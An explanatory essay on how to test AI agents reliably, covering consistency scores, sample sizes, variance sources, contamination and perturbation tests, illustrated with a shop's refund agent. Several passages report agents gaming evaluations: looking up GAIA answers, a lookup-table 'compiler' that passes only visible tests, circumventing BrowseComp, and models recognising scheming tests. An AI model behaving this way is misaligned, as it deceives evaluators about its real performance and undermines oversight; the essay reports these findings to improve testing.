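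They also changed the conditions. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out. In other runs they changed the format of the data without changing its meaning.

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they calculate

(2p − 1)²

for each case, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over cases. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An early version of the study used a formula that gave zero to any case with mixed results. Readers spotted the mistake and the researchers corrected it, so consistency scores from the early version are too low.

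Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. Under the scoring formula, a case with mixed results over five runs loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point. The most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of cases, and the least consistent on between 47% and 70%.

An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for consistency, while one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. The weaker agent scores higher mainly because it keeps failing the same cases, so a buyer should consider consistency and accuracy together.

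Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. For refunds, the order matters less than the final decision, though the variation makes transcripts harder to audit.

Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well but had more trouble with paraphrased instructions. On the dashboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy when the wording changed. Several models that handled paraphrases well on τ-bench did much worse with them on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. The measure counts falls in accuracy but not rises, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the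 loss.

The researchers used only two benchmarks and one harness for each. They warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in April or May 2026, so the dashboard can't show whether later models are more consistent.

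### Mistakes that repetition doesn't reveal

Repeating a case is of little use if the marking is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline cases because a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound cases than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since they were no longer penalised for being confident in a correct answer. Consistency did not reliably improve. An agent that makes the right decision in all five runs of a case with a wrong answer key will fail every run and still get a perfect consistency score. If the refund agent fails a case in every run, the shop should check its own answer before concluding that the agent is wrong.

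Faulty tests can also produce consistent successes. An agent that looks up the answer every time will appear very reliable, however often the evaluator repeats the test. While auditing their GAIA set-up, the Princeton researchers found that agents could open a folder containing the correct answers. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers blocked both routes before producing the final results.

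### Will better agents become consistent anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, although some people expect any sufficiently capable agent to be reliable too. They accept that an agent which never fails is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also report that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while their overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

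That overall score is not ideal for settling the question because it includes whether an agent takes its actions in the same order and uses a similar amount of computing each time, which a customer asking for a refund won't care about. On the narrower measure of consistent outcomes, the four most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the four most consistent, which gives the objection some support.

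How much a tester learns from repeated runs, beyond an agent's average accuracy, depends on how high that accuracy is. If runs are independent, pass^8 can't be higher than pass@1 or lower than pass@1 raised to the eighth power. For an agent with a pass@1 of 99.9%, pass^8 must be between 99.2% and 99.9%, so repeated runs would add little. At 90%, it can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, as with the two refund agents. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80% of the time, so its pass^8 could be anywhere from 17% to 80%, and a buyer would need repeated runs to find out where.

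## How many cases and how many runs are enough?

Suppose the refund agent decides 50 test cases without a mistake. An agent that gets 5.8% of requests wrong would have a 5% chance of doing the same, and it would make about 58 wrong decisions in a week of 1,000 requests. So 50 cases without a mistake can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. To rule out a lower rate, the shop needs more cases, and it can calculate how many before testing starts.

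### How many clean cases rule out a failure rate

If an agent fails on a share f of cases, and the cases are independent of each other, its chance of getting through n cases without failing is (1 − f)^n. The shop wants this chance to be 5% or less for any agent whose failure rate is f or higher. Solving (1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05 for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the agent gets through that many cases without failing, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below f.

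| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A shortcut called the rule of three puts n at roughly 3/f, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f when f is small. So after n clean cases, the shop can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. To show that the agent errs less than once in a thousand decisions, the shop needs nearly 3,000 clean cases, or about three weeks' worth of requests. As with a single success, the 95% confidence level does not reflect what the shop believed beforehand.

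Engineers call this zero-failure testing. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, applied it to software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. They set the software's threshold so that it caught every under-18 in the test. In their simulations, between 71% and 82% of adults could still buy without a manual check. The refund agent could pass a test for wrong payments and refusals by sending every request to staff, so the shop should also record a similar figure, the share of requests the agent decided itself.

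### Allowing for a failure

A zero-failure test rejects many good agents. An agent that errs once in a thousand decisions easily meets a 1% limit, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing one failure and using more cases. The chance of at most one failure in n cases is

(1 − f)^n + n × f × (1 − f)^(n − 1),

and for a failure rate of 1% it drops below 5% at 473 cases. The good agent then passes 92% of the time. Allowing two failures takes 628 cases.

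The shop has to choose the rule before it sees the results. If it plans for 299 cases and decides to extend the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, because it can pass at either length.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures when testing is cheap, because allowing some can hide bad test cases as well as bad decisions. Their concern is reasonable, given how many of τ-bench's airline cases turned out to be faulty. But a shop that has checked its test answers may still want to allow some failures, because otherwise a good enough agent can fail because of one unlucky run.

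Many results will be too close to the required success rate to count as a clear pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, therefore has three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets "inconclusive". For example, if an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 78% to 97%, so the result is inconclusive if the required rate is 85%.

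A test with ample cases for detecting a common failure can be nearly useless for detecting a rare one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a safety test with 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through the test without misbehaving as one that misbehaves 1% of the time. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the better model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so. Kaur also audited eight published test suites and concludes that they are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

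### Why more runs can't replace more cases

The shop might try to save effort by running 20 cases 15 times each, which makes 300 runs. Suppose the agent always mishandles reports of damage noticed late, which make up 5% of requests. If the shop picks its 20 cases at random, there is a 36% chance that none is such a report, in which case all 300 runs may succeed. With 300 different cases, the chance of missing the problem is about one in five million. The n in the zero-failure formula therefore has to be the number of different cases.

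The same is true when the shop wants to estimate an average success rate. Each case has its own success rate, and the variance of these rates is the between-case variance. Runs of a single case also vary, and the average of that variance over all cases is the within-case variance. For T cases with K runs each,

variance of the average = between-case variance / T + within-case variance / (T × K).

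The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both.

Suppose the agent's mean success rate is 90%, the between-case variance is 0.03 and the within-case variance is 0.06. The shop can afford 1,000 runs and could divide them in several ways:

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error (percentage points) |
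|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 |

With 20 cases, the shop knows the success rate only to within about 8 points. Running each case 5,000 times would barely help, because the standard error would still be 3.9 points. Running 58 different cases once each would give the same precision as running 20 cases 50 times each.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways of planning searches for agents that answer questions from what they find on the web. They used three test designs, spending almost the same number of model tokens on each. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two rounds of searching per question and one answer per round. It was 1.18 with 298 questions and three rounds of searching, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two rounds and five answers per round.

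In the same study, making answers more consistent did not make the comparison more precise. At temperature zero, repeated answers from the same documents disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error hardly changed. The study covers one comparison and one family of models.

More questions required more searches, 5,435 compared with 2,128 for the smallest set. Once Ning and colleagues included the price of searching, they couldn't tell whether extra questions or extra answers were better value. The advice to run every case once assumes that new cases are free, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) acknowledges when it derives the same rule.

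For a shop, new cases aren't free, because somebody has to write each one and settle the right answer. If a case costs c to prepare and each run costs r, the best number of runs per case is roughly

√[(within-case variance / between-case variance) × (c / r)].

If a refund case costs £10 to prepare and each run costs 20p, the best number of runs per case is ten. With a budget of £1,000, the shop could run 83 cases ten times each and get a standard error of 2.1 points, or run 98 cases once each and get 3.0. If a person has to mark every run, raising the cost of each run to £5, the best number falls to two.

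### What repeated runs are still for

Repeated runs also reveal cases that the agent gets wrong only sometimes. If the agent mishandles the kettle in one run out of ten, the shop needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. The zero-failure table gives the same number because the formula is the same for repeated runs of one case as for different cases.

One run per case also can't distinguish between the two 90% agents compared earlier, one that errs at random and one that always fails the same tenth of cases. If the shop reruns the 100 or so failures from 1,000 cases, the first agent will get about 90 of them right and the second will get none. A sensible plan is to run every case once, then repeat the cases that failed and those where a mistake would do the most harm. The shop should still estimate the average from the first round, because replacing failures with successful reruns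 would inflate it.

*Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of what they measure, recommends testing at least three rewordings of each question instead of repeating the same wording. This suits the refund agent, since two customers with cracked kettles will rarely write the same message. The shop would still need identical runs to tell whether a difference came from the wording or from chance.

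### Separating cases, wording, graders and runs

A score can depend on how cases are worded and graded as well as on which cases are chosen. Testers can separate these effects using generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests. They first run a generalizability study, in which they vary the factors in combination, for example by having several graders mark several wordings of each case, and estimate how much of the variance in scores is due to each. In a decision study, they then use these estimates to predict how precise other test designs would be. The earlier calculation that an intensive care examination would need eleven cases is one such prediction.

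If the tester combines every case with V wordings and G graders, and runs each combination K times, the variance of the average is approximately

cases / T + wordings / V + graders / G + runs / (T × V × G × K),

where each word stands for the variance from that source. The full formula has further terms for combinations, such as a grader who is strict only about certain cases. The third term doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows. If graders' average marks typically differ from each other's by a standard deviation of 3 points, a shop that uses one grader can't get its standard error below 3 points, even with a million cases. With 1,000 cases, using three graders instead of one would reduce it from about 3.1 points to 2.0.

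Researchers now apply generalizability theory to language models, both as graders and as the systems under test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to models that grade school essays. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to 141 responses from a safety benchmark, graded by three language models. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses added another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

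The pattern was different on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions and an answer key, so it needs no graders. Most of the variance came from the questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the decision study and using the same number of calls mainly on new questions. Testers therefore need to run a small trial of their own rather than copy the percentages from another study, and even that trial can mislead. When Ning and colleagues increased the rounds of searching from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to the questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%.

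The shop also has to decide which sources of variation matter for its claim. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line, and included the variation between harnesses in the margins of error. The published margins had separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard, but with the wider margins all 16 pairs overlapped. The wider margins are relevant to someone who wants to know which model is better in general. A shop that will only ever use one harness can leave that variation out.

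### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, statistical guidance published by NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost equal, but their margins of error are very different.

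In the refund example, running 20 cases 50 times each gave a standard error of 4 points for generalized accuracy. If the shop only wanted to know how the agent does on those 20 cases, the differences between them would add no uncertainty, and the standard error would be 0.8 points. The smaller figure is calculated correctly, but the shop needs generalized accuracy because next week's customers will bring cases that aren't among the 20.

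NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, says two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The guidance tests 22 language models on three benchmarks and recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. These statistical models estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each system is, to separate the two kinds of variance. They often give narrower margins of error than a simple average but require more assumptions about the data.

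Separating variation between questions from variation across repeats of the same question can reveal differences that average scores hide. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logical arguments to check. Performance varied more between questions on the table problems, but was less consistent across repeats of the same question on the fallacies. A tester would therefore learn more from repeating the fallacies than from repeating the table problems. NIST also found that people's difficulty labels only weakly matched what was difficult for the language models. Staff who pick out "hard" refund cases for a test may therefore miss the ones that are hard for the agent.

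### When the formulas don't apply

The calculations above assume that the test cases come up in the same proportions as real requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters with an imaginary program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the program's accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting the cat and dog results by that ratio.

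The shop can do the same with types of request. If a type makes up 1% of requests, a random sample of 299 will contain about three, far too few to judge the agent on that type. The shop can include more requests of that type, then weight each type's result by its share of real requests. These weights will go out of date if fraudsters discover which claims the agent approves and send more of them. The shop should choose cases separately when it searches for failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) likewise treats estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early as separate goals when it compares methods of choosing cases.

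The formulas also assume that cases are independent. If the shop writes 30 cases and makes ten versions of each by changing the names and products, it has 300 cases, but an agent that fails one version will probably fail others. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases count as about 55 independent cases, enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or 6% but not the 1% that 300 independent cases could rule out. Kaur raises the more troubling possibility that a model which recognises a test may adopt one policy for all of it, in which case thousands of clean results would have a single cause.

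Finally, the agent has to stay the same throughout the test, and even a repair changes it. If the agent fails the 212th case and the team corrects its instructions, the 211 earlier successes are results for the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A strict tester would restart the count, preferably with new cases.

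### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers met the limits of this kind of testing long before language models. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing one copy in real time would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

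They allowed one exception, for systems that receive requests slowly but can be tested quickly. A refund agent is such a system, since the shop could run three weeks' requests in an afternoon. But to show that the agent makes a particular mistake less than once in a million decisions, the shop would need about three million cases without that mistake, as many as it receives in 58 years. Even if it could afford the runs, it would have to find that many realistic cases and know the right answer to each.

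Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. After a period without failures, an observer who knew nothing beforehand should expect an even chance of a failure within another period of the same length. So after 3,000 correct refund decisions, the shop should expect a roughly even chance of a mistake in the next 3,000, or about three weeks. A strong prior belief that the agent is reliable would improve those odds, but that belief needs evidence too, and a developer's record isn't enough. If eight earlier agents had all met their targets, an observer with no other knowledge should give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its own.

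Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause most failures tend to show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

Testers can learn more from each case by making failures more likely. Pan and colleagues suggest accelerated testing, such as feeding an agent hostile inputs or deliberately introducing errors. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack makes a bad agent fail 90% of the time and a good one 10%. If the bad agent fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and the good one in 0.05%, withstanding one attack is as strong evidence that an agent is good as passing about 4,400 ordinary cases in a row. An attack that makes both agents fail equally often doesn't help tell them apart.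 Kaur's rates are illustrative, and a tester will seldom know the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers lack a reliable way to translate software failures under stress into a failure rate in normal use.

A second agent that checks the first helps less than it seems to, because some claims are harder than others and both agents may miss the same ones. Two agents that each miss one bad claim in a hundred will both miss only one in ten thousand if their errors are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that used the same model often failed together. Littlewood and Strigini report the same problem in ordinary software, even when separate teams write the programs.

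Live use supplies cases in the right proportions, and staff can count the agent's mistakes while they still review every decision. If they catch nine in ten mistakes, the shop needs about 3,330 decisions with no mistake found to claim a failure rate below 0.1%, instead of the 2,995 it would need if they caught every mistake. Collecting that many takes just over three weeks, and the shop can keep adding evidence as long as the reviews continue and the agent stays the same.

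If the shop can never accept a particular mistake, blocking it in software may be better than more testing. For example, the payment software can reject a refund to any account other than the one that paid for the order, so the shop doesn't have to show that the agent will never send a refund to a stranger's account. A programmer can check a rule that small far more thoroughly than anyone can test the agent. This works only for mistakes that someone can define exactly in advance, so it wouldn't help decide what the shop owes the customer with the cracked kettle.

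## How can test cases be kept unfamiliar to the agent?

Suppose the team behind the refund agent randomly splits last week's 1,000 requests, using 800 for practice and keeping 200 for the test. If the practice requests include thirty about broken mugs and teapots, a test request about a broken jug is barely new, even though the agent hasn't seen it. A random split gives a good estimate of how the agent will handle next week's ordinary requests. To learn how it handles less ordinary ones, the shop has to choose test cases by how much they differ from the practice cases.

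### Degrees of unfamiliarity

If the agent has practised the cracked kettle, the shop could move away from that case in several ways:

| Change | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | "Kettle turned up with a crack in it" | The decision doesn't depend on exact phrasing |
| Different names and numbers | A chipped teapot, ordered 41 days ago | The agent can apply the same reasoning to another order |
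| Missing, surplus or wrong information | The customer forgot the photograph | The agent can cope with flawed input |
| New combination of familiar elements | A cracked kettle, bought with a voucher as a gift | The agent can combine rules it has applied separately |
| New kind of situation | The manufacturer has recalled the kettle | The agent can decide sensibly, or hand over, without a precedent |
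| Later period | Next quarter's requests, after a change of courier | Earlier results still hold under newer conditions |

The order is only rough. An agent may handle the recall well and still mishandle a reworded message, so a good score is evidence mainly about the kind of change the shop tested. Next quarter's requests will include changes of every kind.

### Rewording, renaming and new numbers

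Small changes to a test case can help show whether an agent solves the problem or recognises it. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which an agent works out what a compiled program does to recover a secret string called a flag. The challenges came from two public collections, picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF. People publish solutions to such challenges online, so a model may have been trained on the answers.

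The researchers first gave each model a challenge's description without the program. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges. It could hardly have worked these flags out from the descriptions, so it had almost certainly memorised them. No model produced a complete flag for an NYU-CTF challenge.

They then took challenges that three of the models had solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and had each model try again. The models still solved most of them. On picoCTF, no model's success rate fell by more than 5 points. On NYU-CTF, renaming lowered the success rate by 7.7 points for Opus 4.7, 18.8 for Codex and 30 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by 7.7, 12.5 and 25 points, respectively.

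These drops probably exaggerate how much the models relied on familiar wording. Each model had one attempt at each version, and the researchers retested only challenges that it had already solved. An agent that has an 80% chance of solving each challenge would lose about 20 points in such a retest even with unchanged wording. The samples were also small. Codex had solved only about 16 of the NYU-CTF challenges, so its 18.8-point drop amounts to three challenges. Rabanser and colleagues ran the original instructions as often as the reworded ones, and some of their agents still lost accuracy.

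Changing the numbers in a problem can lower a model's accuracy even when the method stays the same. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, replaced the numbers in school arithmetic problems with other small numbers, so that the same steps led to a new answer. On GSM8K, a set of problems that take two to eight steps, the accuracy of three models fell by 12 to 26 points. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, it mostly stayed near or above 98%. The original problems were ones that a model had already answered correctly, so chance may explain part of the fall. Even so, a shop whose agent calculates simple refunds correctly should separately test refunds that take several steps, such as a partial return from a discounted order.

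### Missing, surplus and wrong information

Real requests arrive with gaps and mistakes. A customer may forget the order number, or the agent's files may still include an outdated policy. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such problems by changing one of four parts of a task: the user's message, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of a tool. It changed each part in three ways, by removing something the agent needed, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error, which produced 12 variants of each task.

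The researchers gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon consists of long jobs across several software applications. On each benchmark, each model attempted each of the 25 original tasks and 300 variants once.

Every model did worse on the variants. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Some of the APEX-Agents results show how little the original score predicted the loss:

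| Model | Original tasks | Variants | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |

A buyer who looked only at the original tasks would have chosen DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored highest of the ten models on those tasks but lost almost half its score on the variants. Hunyuan and Qwen tied on the original tasks, but Qwen's score fell nearly three times as much as Hunyuan's on the variants.

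Which changes did the most harm depended on the kind of work. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedure were the most harmful, and irrelevant additions hurt more than omissions or errors. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message was by far the most harmful. Subtle errors could also do more harm than obvious ones. Giving Hunyuan a false description of a tool lowered its success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message.

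The agents seldom questioned what they were given. Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task but failed on the variant. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect a fault in its instructions, context or tools in any of the 30. One task was to calculate the value that a takeover would add to the buyer, and the researchers had deleted a figure from the agent's notes. The agent could have asked for the figure or found it in a presentation it already had, but it calculated without it and answered $2,097 million. The correct answer was $5,871.6 million.

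With 25 tasks per benchmark and one attempt at each, the scores for the original tasks are imprecise, and two models that tie at 64 could really be 10 points apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models tested, also chose what to change in each task, which may have helped it. A second model checked the variants, and the researchers don't mention any human check. The overall decline is still convincing because all ten models did worse on both benchmarks and the researchers, unlike those who retested solved challenges, hadn't picked tasks the models had already solved.

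### New combinations and new situations

An agent that can handle each element of a case may still fail when the elements are combined. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 substantial programs, including a database and a compiler, from written specifications. The agents could run a visible set of tests, each covering one feature, as often as they liked. A hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

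The agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. The worst gaps were larger for larger programs, growing by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though the relationship was loose. Giving agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap.

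One agent had to write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. It put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Far more of the gaps between visible and hidden scores came from features that didn't work together or from neglected edge cases.

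Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the over 900 test programs in a well-known suite that its developers used. It then passed 83.3% of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests, but 150 of these came from the same suite, so they weren't really hidden. If it passed all 150 again, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest. In nearly all its failures, it accepted faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The developers' suite had tested it only on correct programs.

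It is hard to construct a wholly new kind of situation when nobody outside the developer knows what a model has seen. Chess offers a partial solution. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by random moves and missing from a database of master games, and 500 with pieces placed at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of these positions respectively. Illegal moves are a useful measure because the rules are the same in every position, whereas the quality of a move may suffer because a position is difficult. More reasoning helped GPT-5 considerably on all three sets, so the results at the lowest setting don't show the best that models can do.

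The shop can keep its newest month of requests from the team and use it as the later period, because good results can fade with time, as they did in the flight-delay study.

### How hidden cases become familiar

A model's training data may include the test cases or their answers, as it evidently did with some picoCTF flags. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, as agents did in the Princeton researchers' GAIA set-up. Blocking sites known to host the answers helps only until somebody posts a copy elsewhere.

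Scores on a hidden test set can become misleading if a team repeatedly uses them to choose between versions of an agent, even if it never sees the cases. Suppose the team tries 20 versions on the same 100 hidden cases. If every version has a true success rate of 90%, the best score will typically be about 95% by luck alone. The team will keep that version and report 95%, but the agent will get only 90% of new cases right. When the versions do differ, the team will also tend to keep changes that happen to suit those 100 cases.

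Hidden cases can also be familiar because their writer thinks like the team. If the writer and the team both start from the shop's list of common complaints, the hidden cases will have new names and details but the same structure as the team's own cases, and they will miss whatever the list leaves out.

### Defences and their weaknesses

A private test set keeps cases out of training data and off the web, as long as nobody leaks it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester still has to send the developer the cases and trust it not to train on them. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the cases harder to find. Cuadron and colleagues could find the errors in τ-bench's airline cases because the benchmark was public.

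The agent can't have seen the exact answers to newly written cases, but having people write them is slow and expensive, and people reuse patterns they know. The shop may get more variety from someone who has never seen the team's list, such as a new employee.

Software can easily generate variants of old cases. These variants expose an agent that has memorised one answer, but an agent that has practised the general pattern will still find most of them familiar. Changing more of the case doesn't always help because heavy rewriting can distort the task, as Benkraouda and colleagues note.

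If a case arose after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned its answer in training. But new cases may be harder or easier than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones. Benkraouda and colleagues altered existing challenges partly to avoid this problem. A recent case can also still be familiar, since this month's cracked kettle is much like last month's. A set of new cases loses its advantage when the shop moves to a model that finished training later.

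Using each set of test cases only once stops a team from repeatedly adjusting its agent to the same cases. The shop then needs a steady supply of new cases, and it can't compare this month's score directly with last month's because the cases differ. It can instead run the old and new versions of the agent on the fresh set, then give those cases to the team for practice.

### When the agent recognises a test

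Even when a case is new, an agent may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". If an agent is more careful when it thinks somebody is marking its work, it will do better in the test than on the job.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that in up to a third of runs testing for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). Apollo and OpenAI also studied training that discourages scheming. The training reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that the models improved partly because they recognised the tests.

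Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts of both. They asked each model several questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, which suggests that later models may do better still.

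The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well models can recognise tests, not how often they notice them unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that in one test of whether Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as its makers intended, the model mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. It may have noticed more often without saying so.

Results are mixed on whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews one experiment in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most a small effect on the answers of models with publicly available weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined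 to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Recognising a test can also help an agent cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and circumvented the test.

The refund shop can make its test look like ordinary work by using real requests with the personal details changed, realistic order records and the same tools as in live use. It can then use Li and colleagues' method of asking the model to tell test cases from real requests. If the model can't tell them apart when asked, it probably won't do so unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. The shop can avoid much of the problem by having the agent draft decisions on live requests for staff to approve.

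### Do odd cases test anything real?

The owner may object that strange variants test situations that never arise. The chess positions with randomly placed pieces are an extreme example, since many could never occur in a game between people.

The objection is right that the shop should estimate success rates without cases that never occur. But an odd case can still show whether an agent has learned a rule or only its common uses. If an agent refunds more than the customer paid when an order contains 40 kettles, the shop has found a fault that could also affect an order of three.

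Even an unusual case must be solvable, and the best check is to have somebody solve it. For every task, SpecBench has a reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests. A member of staff can try to decide a refund case with only the information and tools the agent will have. If the tester has removed a necessary fact, the agent must be able to find it elsewhere or get it by asking. Xu and colleagues had a simulated user supply missing facts on request.

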